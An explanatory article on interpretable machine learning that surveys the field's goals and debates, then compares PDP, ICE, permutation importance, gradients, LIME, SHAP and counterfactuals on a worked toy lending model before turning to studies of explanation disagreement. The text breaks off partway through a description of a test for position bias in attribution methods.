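# Interpretable Machine Learning: What It Aims to Deliver, What Its Descriptions Leave Out, and How They Are Misread

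## What is interpretable machine learning, and what is it meant to deliver?

Interpretable machine learning (IML) is a research field that tries to describe trained machine learning models in terms people can understand. Much of the literature calls it explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Its methods produce charts, scores, rules and short statements about a model. The people who want these range from engineers looking for faults to loan applicants rejected by a bank's software.

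A machine learning model is a function that takes in features, such as a person's age or income, and returns a prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Age and pre-existing conditions are features, and death is the target, the quantity being predicted. A learning algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions come close to the recorded outcomes of past patients. The model succeeds if its predictions are also accurate for new patients. This procedure does not require the parameters to be understandable to a person.

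### Why the parameters do not explain the prediction

In a small model the parameters can mean a good deal. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through an example with data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics, and fits a straight line:

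predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both fitted numbers are easy to interpret. A pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has a predicted maths grade of 10.46, and each additional point in Portuguese raises that prediction by 0.77 points. The researcher can also give a 95% confidence interval for the slope (0.63 to 0.91), provided that a straight line was a reasonable assumption.

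She then trains a small neural network on all the features in the data set, and the mean squared error on pupils outside the training data drops from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain may come from the extra features rather than the network; the example does not separate the two. The network multiplies the features by a table of weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over three layers. A high weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights, so she cannot look up a number equivalent to the 0.77.

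Large collections of decision trees are hard to interpret for a different reason. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and anyone can follow a short one. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown on a slightly different sample of the data. A patient reader could follow any one tree, but that wouldn't show how the forest reached its prediction, which depends on all of them.

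### The main divisions

Researchers can keep a model small enough to read, which makes it inherently interpretable, or they can train whatever predicts best and then describe it with a post-hoc method, which leaves the model unchanged. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives a good example of a readable model, a list of rules that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year. The rules were learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side has a risk of 58.9%. If that rule does not apply, the doctor moves to the next line, and the list ends after seven lines.

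The type of model does not guarantee readability. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a very deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Some researchers would still allow only readable models where the stakes are high.

Descriptions can also be global, covering the model's behaviour over all the data, or local, covering a single prediction. In the critical-care example, a global method gives age one importance score for the model, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. Some methods are model-agnostic, meaning they only need to feed in inputs and read the outputs, so they work on any model. Others are model-specific and rely on some property of the model, such as its output varying smoothly enough with the inputs for a program to calculate the slope.

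Every post-hoc method takes in an entire function and returns something much smaller, such as a number, a curve, a list of scores or an example. A descriptor is any method that summarises one property of a model in this way. The term comes from Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, who use "property descriptor" only for methods that also answer a question about the world behind the data. The scope of a description is the set of questions a reader can answer with it. For example, permutation feature importance is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles the values of one feature. If shuffling income makes a credit model much worse, the model's accuracy depends on income. The number doesn't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk, so that question is outside its scope.

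*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) does not treat this narrowness as a defect. People put no limit on how complex a model can be but want simple descriptions of it, so each technique has to show one aspect and neglect others. Problems arise when someone reads the description as an account of the whole model.

### What people want from it

Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of ad servers and the sorting of mail by postal code, where either mistakes have minor consequences or long use has tested the system well enough. They argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system in a form that a computer could optimise or an engineer could test. They distinguish this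 from uncertainty, which can be calculated, as with an estimate of a missile's position. Incompleteness can't be calculated in this way because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or everything that would count as unfair. Lipton had made much the same point a year earlier, arguing that people demand interpretation when accuracy on test data does not reflect the real consequences of using the model.

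Debugging is the clearest case. Murdoch and colleagues cite a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. Its developers had built it from parts they could inspect separately, and one part linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively and the treatment had worked. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given those patients low priority. Test accuracy could not have revealed this problem, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care.

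An audit checks a model against a legal or ethical standard. Murdoch and colleagues show a chart of feature importance scores for one "Mr. Z", whom a model rated as likely to be arrested. Race has the largest score, and they conclude that the model discriminates by race. Haufe and colleagues warn against this kind of inference in general, because a model may put weight on a protected attribute only to cancel out variation that the attribute causes in other features. A description of a model can therefore fall short of what an audit needs, even when the audit's goal is clear.

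People affected by a decision have other uses for an explanation. They may want to contest the decision or to get recourse, meaning advice on what to change so that the next application succeeds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people, under certain circumstances, a right to clear and meaningful explanations.

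Scientists hope interpretable machine learning will lead to discoveries. For example, a disease might depend on several genetic factors acting together in a way that classical statistics would miss but a flexible model would pick up. Researchers could then use a description of the model to decide which factors to test in the laboratory.

Another goal of interpretable machine learning is trust. The American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and, according to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, made users' trust its central objective. More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that trust tied with understanding patterns in data as the most common goal.

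### How the goals conflict

One good explanation cannot serve all these purposes, and counterfactual explanations show why. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in the account.

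Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 for understanding decisions, contesting them and seeking recourse. Freiesleben and König show that these uses call for different counterfactuals, which differ in how they treat age. Suppose the bank's model would also have approved the same applicant at 25. This is useless as advice because she cannot become younger, so a method that looks for advice has to hold age fixed. But the same fact could be her best evidence in a complaint about age discrimination, and a method that holds age fixed will never produce it. A bank could therefore give every rejected applicant accurate and useful advice without revealing the grounds for a complaint. If she wants to understand the model, one nearby point where the decision changes tells her very little about the rest of it.

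Advice can also work against the lender. Lipton observed that American borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This improves their debt ratio without changing their ability to repay. The borrower gets successful recourse, but the score becomes a worse predictor for the bank. Haufe and colleagues find the same problem in recourse generally, because people tend to assume that a change that alters the prediction will also alter the real outcome.

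Another conflict is between checking a model and learning from it. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues call these aims model audit and scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and has an outside standard to judge it by. She may well want to know how it behaves even on unrealistic combinations of features, because faults there still count. A scientist has no such standard, relies on the model being roughly right, and cares only about behaviour that corresponds to something real. Freiesleben and colleagues think much of the disagreement over which method is correct comes from confusing these two aims.

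### Attempts to define the field

Because the field has so many purposes, several authors have tried to define it. Lipton's 2016 paper mainly criticized researchers for calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and found that they meant several things by it. Some meant transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm is well understood. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which may not show how the model works. The popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true under some of these meanings and false under others.

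His more serious charge concerned the problem the field was trying to solve. Better methods can replace bad ones when the problem makes sense, but if its formulation is flawed, he wrote, "neither algorithms nor experiments are sufficient". He also noticed that hardly anyone had worked on contestability, although European legislators were already asking for it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim approached the matter through evaluation. They defined interpretability loosely, as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and asked what evidence would show that a method had it. They describe three kinds:

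- Application-grounded evaluation puts the method in front of the people it is for, doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Explanations written by humans serve as the baseline.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. A participant might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and measures a formal stand-in, such as how few features a model uses. It suits best a stand-in that experiments with people have already validated, though it may also serve when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

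Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule was that the claim should match the evaluation. A sparsity score, for example, is not enough to support a claim that a method helps doctors. Freiesleben and König accept the rule but deny that every paper needs human subjects. They argue that the number of possible "explanations" is unlimited, so experimenters need some idea of what would count as one before testing. When the purpose is to estimate a definite quantity, speed and accuracy determine which method is better. This seems right, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule still applies to any method that is supposed to help a person do something.

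Murdoch and colleagues proposed three criteria for interpretable machine learning in 2019. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, which others call faithfulness, is how well the description captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the description gives a particular audience insight into a problem it cares about. A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer testing an image classifier for racial bias need different things from a model. Predictive and descriptive accuracy can conflict, since simple models are easier to describe accurately but sometimes predict worse.

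Descriptive accuracy is harder to measure than predictive accuracy. Researchers can score a prediction against the recorded outcome, but they have no such record of what a model has learned. Murdoch and colleagues criticized researchers for relying on a few hand-picked examples that looked reasonable. They suggested using simulations instead, in which researchers generate data from a known rule, train a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and check whether the description of the model recovers the rule.

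High accuracy of both kinds does not settle what readers may conclude. The pneumonia model fitted its records, and the curve for asthma described the model correctly, but someone who inferred that asthma protects against pneumonia would have been wrong. Murdoch and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they treat causal inference as a separate subject.

Researchers also disagree about what the field describes. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract knowledge about relationships in data. Afroogh and colleagues say in their glossary that "explanation" in XAI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The second definition could suit an auditor checking a model, but not a geneticist using one to learn about genes.

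### Explanation, justification and trust

Freiesleben and König distinguish explaining a decision, which means giving the actual reasons for it, from justifying it, which means giving good reasons. The two often differ because the actual reasons may not be good ones. In Lipton's example, admissions officers credit their choices to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality", but journalists and social scientists have shown that these words often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

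Software can do something similar with no intent to deceive. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another, trained on remarks by human players, comments on the strategy. The commentary may sound sensible but have little to do with how the first model picked its move.

This is why Freiesleben and König reject trust as a goal. If the aim is to make people trust a model, a plausible justification will work at least as well as a true explanation, and researchers will drift towards whatever viewers find convincing. They see this in heatmaps that highlight only the parts of a picture where a human would look, which can reassure viewers that the model reasons as people do. An explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust the model, and if the model is bad, a good explanation should reduce their trust in it.

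Afroogh and colleagues collect similar evidence. In one study, people reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were genuine or placebos with no useful information. In another, the accuracy of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model that came with explanations. One would have hoped that the explanations would protect the clinicians from the model's bias, but they failed to, although this figure does not show that they caused the drop.

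Defenders of the DARPA programme can reply that its aim was calibrated trust, meaning that people should rely on the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. That is a much better goal, and researchers can measure it, but to do so they have to count how often users catch the model's errors. Asking users how much they trust the model doesn't measure this.

### Which complaints survive in 2026

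The field has produced many methods in the seven to ten years since the papers by Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Murdoch and colleagues, but Lipton's main complaint still applies. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that researchers still do not agree on what constitutes an explanation, and that the field developed its methods before it had settled its objectives. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty, find no agreement on whom explanations are for, what they should achieve or how to measure success. Haufe, a member of that group, makes a more pointed criticism with his own co-authors. They argue that the inventors of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, never defined which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights is correct by definition.

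The vocabulary is not settled either. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some authors distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use the words interchangeably. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats the formal conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question and proposes an answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes another, while quoting an earlier author's view that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) traces the ambiguity back to the 1980s. The question of purpose also came late to Christoph Molnar's standard introduction to the field, where the chapter *Goals of Interpretability* appeared only in the third edition, as he notes in a footnote.

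Critics who agree on what is wrong with interpretable machine learning disagree about how to fix it. Moshkovitz and colleagues want clear definitions and tests before more methods. Afroogh and colleagues would largely give up on explaining complex models to end users and have experts certify the outputs instead, much as doctors prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works. They argue, in part, that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would just reproduce the model. Freiesleben and König's view of descriptions offers a way around this, since a description can be correct about one property of a model without reproducing the rest, though it helps only if users know which property it describes.

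Moshkovitz and colleagues single out counterfactual explanations as the exception because they have a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. Günther and colleagues show that this objective still leaves a lot open. An applicant who is told she needs $14,000 in her account will assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold two years later when she has saved the money, but the definition of a counterfactual guarantees neither.

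## What does each kind of description measure, and what does it leave out?

The standard descriptors are easiest to compare on a model so small that anyone can check the answers by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is either +1 or −1, using the formula

f = 2·x1·x2 + x3

and approves everyone whose score is above 0. The first term adds 2 when x1 and x2 match and subtracts 2 when they differ. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The third feature adds or subtracts 1 regardless of the other two. Since 1 can never outweigh 2, the lender approves exactly those applicants whose first two features match. x3 changes the score but never the decision.

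All eight combinations of values are equally common, so the features are independent and the problems caused by correlated features don't arise. The average score is 0. Suppose also that the true outcome always equals f, so the model makes no errors. One applicant has the values (1, −1, 1). Her score is 2·1·(−1) + 1 = −1, and the lender turns her down.

### ICE curves and partial dependence plots

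An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve takes one person and varies one feature while the others stay fixed:

ICE(v) = f(v, the person's other features)

If the applicant's x1 goes from −1 to 1, her score falls from 3 to −1. The same change in x2 raises her score from −1 to 3, and in x3 it raises her score from −3 to −1. Each curve shows how the model would score this person if one feature were different. It doesn't show how changing two features together would affect the score, whether other people's curves look similar, or which of the fixed features gives the curve its shape.

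A partial dependence plot (PDP) does the same for everyone and takes the average over all n people in the data:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of person i)

The article on *pdp*, a package for the statistical language R, describes how to compute partial dependence. The analyst copies the data, sets the chosen feature to v in every row and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for the next value. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, notes that this is equivalent to averaging all the ICE curves.

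For x1 the average is 2·v·(average of x2) + (average of x3). Both averages are 0, so the plot is flat. The plot for x2 is flat for the same reason. The ICE curves for x1 rise by 4 from left to right for the half of applicants with x2 = 1 and fall by 4 for the half with x2 = −1. For x3 the interaction term averages to 0, so PD(v) = v, a line that rises from −1 to 1.

Someone who saw only these three plots would probably conclude that the model uses x3 and ignores the rest. The plots correctly show that the average score stays at 0 as x1 changes, but every individual's score changes with x1.

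A partial dependence plot (PDP) of a fitted model can hide effects that cancel out on average. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated an outcome that rises by 6 for each unit increase in X2 when a third feature is zero or higher and falls by 6 when it is negative. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on 1,000 observations. The PDP for X2 showed almost no influence, while the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves split into a rising and a falling group.

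For this reason they recommend drawing the ICE curves behind the PDP. ICE curves show that a feature interacts with something, but they do not identify the other feature. A PDP over two features can identify it. In the lender's model, the joint plot of x1 and x2 is 2 where they match and −2 where they differ, while the two separate plots are 0 everywhere, so the whole effect is interaction. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu's H-statistic expresses this comparison as a number. It has to be computed for each pair of features, and a model with 20 features has 190 pairs. Most such measures also miss interactions among three or more features.

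A PDP shows how the average prediction changes when the analyst sets a feature to a given value for everybody. It doesn't show whether any individual's prediction follows the average, or how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature.

### Permutation feature importance

Permutation feature importance (PFI) addresses accuracy. The analyst measures the error on test data before and after shuffling one feature's column:

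PFI = (error after shuffling) − (error before)

Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. In the example, the error before shuffling is 0, so a feature's importance equals the average squared error after shuffling it. Shuffling x1 over a large data set leaves about half of the applicants with the value they already had. The rest get the opposite value, which moves their score by 4 and gives a squared error of 16, so the importance of x1 is 8. The same calculation gives 8 for x2. A wrong x3 moves the score by only 2, which gives a squared error of 4 and an importance of 2.

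So x3, the only feature whose PDP has any slope, ranks last. PFI picks up the interaction because shuffling x1 breaks its match with x2, but it counts the interaction twice, once in each feature's score. Shuffling x1 and x2 together raises the error by 8, the same as shuffling either one alone, so the two scores of 8 can't be added to get the features' joint importance. More generally, Molnar and colleagues note that PFI mixes a feature's own importance with that of all its interactions.

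The scores also depend on how the analyst measures error. With absolute error instead of squared error, they become 2, 2 and 1, so x3 looks half as important as x1 rather than a quarter as important. If the analyst counts wrong decisions, they become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. As with income in the credit model, the scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and they don't describe any particular applicant.

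### Gradients

The gradient is the list of slopes of the model at one point:

gradient for xj = ∂f/∂xj

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if one feature moved by a tiny amount. For neural networks, a single backward pass gives all the slopes, so the gradient is among the descriptions that need the least computation. In the example, the slopes are 2·x2, 2·x1 and 1, which are −2, 2 and 1 for the applicant. These have the same signs as the slopes of her ICE curves. Lowering x1 or raising x2 would help her.

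A slope at one point is a poor guide to larger changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still get a gradient near zero, because the model is flat at that point. The gradient can also depend on how the model scores inputs that never occur. If the lender replaced x3 with x3³, every possible applicant would get the same score as before, because 1³ = 1 and (−1)³ = −1. But the gradient for x3 would rise from 1 to 3, which would move x3 from last place to first. The gradient also doesn't show why the applicant scored below average.

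Several popular methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the input with random noise added. If the signs are kept, this gives −2, 2 and 1 again in the example. Gradient times Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives −2, −2 and 1. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input and averages the slopes along the straight line from there to the actual input:

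IG for xj = (xj − baseline xj) × (average of ∂f/∂xj along the line)

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the result is −1, −1 and 1. These numbers add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's, which raw gradients do not generally do. Two of the methods give x2 a positive number and two give it a negative one. The raw slope measures how the score would change if x2 rose a little, while the two methods that give a negative number multiply that slope by x2's value, which is negative for this applicant.

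### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no slopes, only predictions. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes the steps. The program samples variations of the input, weights them by how close they are to it, and fits a linear model to the predictions. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses b0, b1, b2 and so on to minimise

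Σ w(z) × [f(z) − b0 − b1·z1 − b2·z2 − …]²

where z runs over the variations and w(z) is the weight. Many versions also limit the number of features in the linear model.

Suppose all eight possible applicants get equal weight. Because the features are balanced and independent, each coefficient is then the average of f times that feature. For x1, this is the average of 2·x2 + x1·x3, which is 0. The coefficient is also 0 for x2, and it is 1 for x3. The best linear approximation of the model is therefore x3, which accounts for only one fifth of the variance in the scores.

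Equal weights are an extreme case, because they make LIME's explanation no longer local. If a sample's weight is instead divided by three for each feature that differs from the applicant's, the coefficients become −1, 1 and 1. As the weights concentrate further on the applicant, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is −2, 2 and 1. The coefficient for x1 can therefore be anywhere between 0 and −2, depending on a setting that need not appear in the explanation.

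LIME finds the linear formula that best approximates the model in a chosen neighbourhood. It does not show whether that neighbourhood suits the user's purpose or how the model behaves outside it. Users should check how well the formula fits, because in the equal-weights case a poor fit is the only warning that something is missing.

### SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are the applicant's feature values, and the payout is the difference between her score and the average score. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in S have her values and the others take values drawn from a reference data set. With p features, the SHAP value of feature j is

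φj = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weights look worse than they are. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time in random order. The SHAP value of a feature is the average change in the expected score at the moment of its reveal.

Three features can be revealed in six orders. In three of them, x1 comes before x2, and revealing x1 = 1 doesn't change the expected score because x2 could still take either value. In the other three, x2 = −1 is already known, so revealing x1 = 1 shows that the two do not match, which lowers the expected score by 2. The average change over the six orders is −1. The same reasoning gives −1 for x2. Revealing x3 = 1 always adds 1. The SHAP values are therefore −1, −1 and 1, and they add up to −1, her score minus the average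 score.

The Shapley formula is the only one that has this adding-up property and three others: interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the prediction gets 0, and the values for a sum of models are the sums of the values for each model. *Shapley Values*, also a chapter of Molnar's textbook, treats the adding-up property as the method's great advantage over LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to anything. The exact formula requires a prediction for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible in general beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP approximates the values with a weighted linear regression over a sample of the subsets, and TreeSHAP calculates them exactly for models built from decision trees.

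The four properties leave the choice of reference data open. The lender could compare the applicant with one approved applicant instead of with everybody. Against (1, 1, 1), she differs only in x2, so x2 gets −4 and the others get 0. Against (−1, −1, 1), who was also approved with a score of 3, she differs only in x1, so x1 gets the whole −4. Sarpong and Commey use a similar product of two features to show what they call "disagreement without error". In the textbook's example, a model classifies a penguin as male, and narrowing the reference data from all penguins to the penguin's own species makes body weight the reason.

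The most common misreading of a SHAP value is to treat it as advice. Lowering x1, which is already at its maximum, would get the applicant approved, even though x1 counted against her and so seems like something she should raise. x2 has the same SHAP value, but she would need to raise it. *Shapley Values* warns that a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and recommends showing ICE curves alongside SHAP values. A SHAP value also does not measure how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without the feature.

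A SHAP value also doesn't separate a feature's own effect from its share in an interaction. The −1 for x1 comes entirely from its mismatch with x2, while the 1 for x3 doesn't depend on any other feature, yet the two values are the same size. SHAP interaction values, an extension of the method, would assign 0 to x1 and x2 individually and −2 to the pair. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes another way to report the two kinds of effect separately.

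Analysts often turn SHAP into a global measure by averaging the absolute values over all the data. Every applicant's SHAP value for each feature is 1 or −1, so all three features come out equally important, whereas PFI gave 8, 8 and 2. The two measures can differ far more. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 noise features unrelated to the target. PFI on test data showed all of them to be irrelevant, since none helped the model predict. SHAP importance was above zero for many, because the model had fitted chance patterns and was using them. Both results were correct, but an analyst needs SHAP importance here to find out what the model relies on, and PFI to find out what helps it predict new cases.

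### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the decision and not the score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, who prove how little local explanations can reveal about very complex models, define the strict version as the smallest change that alters the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

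where ‖v‖ is the size of the change v. In practice the search program may not find the nearest such input. "Nearest" depends in turn on how the designer weighs a year of age against a thousand dollars of income.

The applicant has two nearest counterfactuals. Changing x1 to −1 or x2 to 1 would raise her score to 3, and she would be approved. If a program returns only one of these changes, she will not learn about the other, which might be much easier for her. If it returns both, she may make both changes. Her features would then be (−1, 1, 1), and because x1 and x2 still would not match, her score would remain −1 and the lender would refuse her again.

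x3 cannot change the decision for any applicant, so no counterfactual will include it. But x3 raised her score by 1 compared with the average, and a lender that used the score to set interest rates would need to know that. Counterfactuals do not measure such contributions, and a counterfactual for one applicant does not show how close any other applicant is to a different decision.

### What the example shows about rankings

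| Description | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP, from −1 to 1 | flat | flat | rises by 2 |
| Applicant's ICE curve, from −1 to 1 | falls by 4 | rises by 4 | rises by 2 |
| PFI, squared error | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Gradient for the applicant | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP values for the applicant | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Does flipping it alone win approval? | yes | yes | no |

Every entry in the table is correct, but the methods rank the features differently. x3 is the only feature that matters according to the PDP and equal-weights LIME. It is the least important according to PFI and the gradient, its SHAP value is the same size as the others', and it is irrelevant to the counterfactuals. There is no single right ranking, because "important" means something different in each row.

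Some of the difference arises because the last row concerns the decision, while the others concern the score. If the lender applied SHAP to the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, x3 would get 0 and the other two inputs −0.25 each, which agrees with the counterfactuals. The PDPs would be more misleading for the decision than for the score, because all three would be flat at 0.5, as if the decision did not depend on any of the inputs.

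The interaction causes most of the remaining differences between the methods. Without it, the model would be f = x3, and every method would pick out x3 as the only feature that affects the score. Because of the interaction, methods that average over x2 lose the effect of x1, while methods that hold x2 at the applicant's value keep it. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's scores rise with x1 across the population can still use the flat PDP, but it doesn't show how x1 affects the applicant's score.

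### How often methods disagree on real models

Practitioners had noticed such conflicts long before anyone measured them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at three American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

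The 25 interviewees also described what they count as a conflict between explanations. Twenty-four said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, which is right, since a LIME coefficient is a slope and a SHAP value is a share of a difference. They instead compared the top features, their order, and their signs. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards granting one.

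Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same position, sign agreement requires them to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. For the lender's applicant, the sign agreement between SHAP and the gradient is two thirds over all three features, because they differ on the sign of x2.

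They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The four datasets were two tables, a collection of news texts and a set of photographs. One table, COMPAS, lists seven features and a reoffending risk score for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for more than one defendant. On the news texts, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words.

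Feature agreement was somewhat higher on COMPAS, where chance alone produces high agreement. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random selections of five from seven share 71% of their members on average. The figures for order and sign are therefore more informative.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole regions of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The two pairs differed in both method and unit, so these results do not show which caused the gap.

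Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as they do for the lender's applicant. There the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give the signs −, + and +, while Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients both give −, − and +. Krishna and colleagues found the same grouping, with strong agreement within each pair and disagreement between the pairs. They suggest that complex models make it harder for methods to find "the true explanation", so that the methods produce "differently false explanations" instead. This assumes that there is one true explanation, which their own results give some reason to doubt. A good part of the disagreement on real models probably doesn't mean that any method is wrong.

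Random noise is another possible source of disagreement, because LIME and KernelSHAP both work from samples. Krishna and colleagues largely ruled it out for their study by increasing the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, but users may not do the same. Patel trained a random forest on American census data to predict high incomes and explained its predictions for 120 people, repeating each explanation with different random seeds. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP, but the settings did not give the two methods equal amounts of computation.

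Patel also rounded each person's age to the middle of a band before passing it to the unchanged model. KernelSHAP's value for age changed by more than its own noise in all six versions of the test, while LIME's did so in only two. Depending on the version, between 45% and 94% of people got a markedly different SHAP explanation even though their predicted class stayed the same. But the overall rankings hardly changed, so on this data set neither noise nor rounding could explain conflicts as large as those on COMPAS.

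### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 13 academics and 12 people from industry, 12 of whom they had already interviewed for the study. Participants called the explanations mostly or completely different in 68% of their answers. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so this figure is weak evidence of how common disagreement is.

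When participants chose one explanation over another, about a third of the time they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third of the time they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23% of cases they said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for Gradient times Input.

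None of these reasons concerns what the user wanted to know. Matching intuition is the worst reason, because an accurate explanation of a bad model should look wrong. Theory is a better one, but the properties behind SHAP guarantee that the score is divided fairly among the features, not that the applicant gets good advice.

Of the 14 participants who reported meeting such disagreements, 12 used rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them in their daily work, which is the paper's headline figure of 86%. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no method, one of whom wrote "no clear answer to me". The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is far too small for the percentage to mean much, but notably, people who worked with these methods professionally had so little guidance.

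Later work has tried several ways to resolve such disagreements. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. This changes the model as well as its description. The lender could make most of the methods agree by dropping the interaction, but the model would then miss four fifths of the variance in the outcome. Two of Krishna's participants suggested measuring faithfulness, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared the available measures on tabular data and found that they disagree too.

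Using a single method does not remove disagreement either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to compare different types of model that made the same predictions, and the attributions still differed. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. In the lender's case, for example, a flat PDP alongside a PFI of 8 strongly suggests that x1 interacts with another feature. An analyst who used only one of these methods would have missed this.

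### Preferences built into the methods

Random noise and differences in what attribution methods measure may not fully explain why their results differ. Some methods could also be biased toward certain inputs regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias in two language models that classify text, BERT and its successor ModernBERT, using six attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients.

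In their first test, each input was a random string of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. There was nothing to learn, so the trained models performed at chance level. Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each method rated most important in each of 1,000 test inputs, and repeated this with ten differently seeded versions of each model. If neither the model nor the method was biased by position, the top token would appear equally often in all 20 positions.

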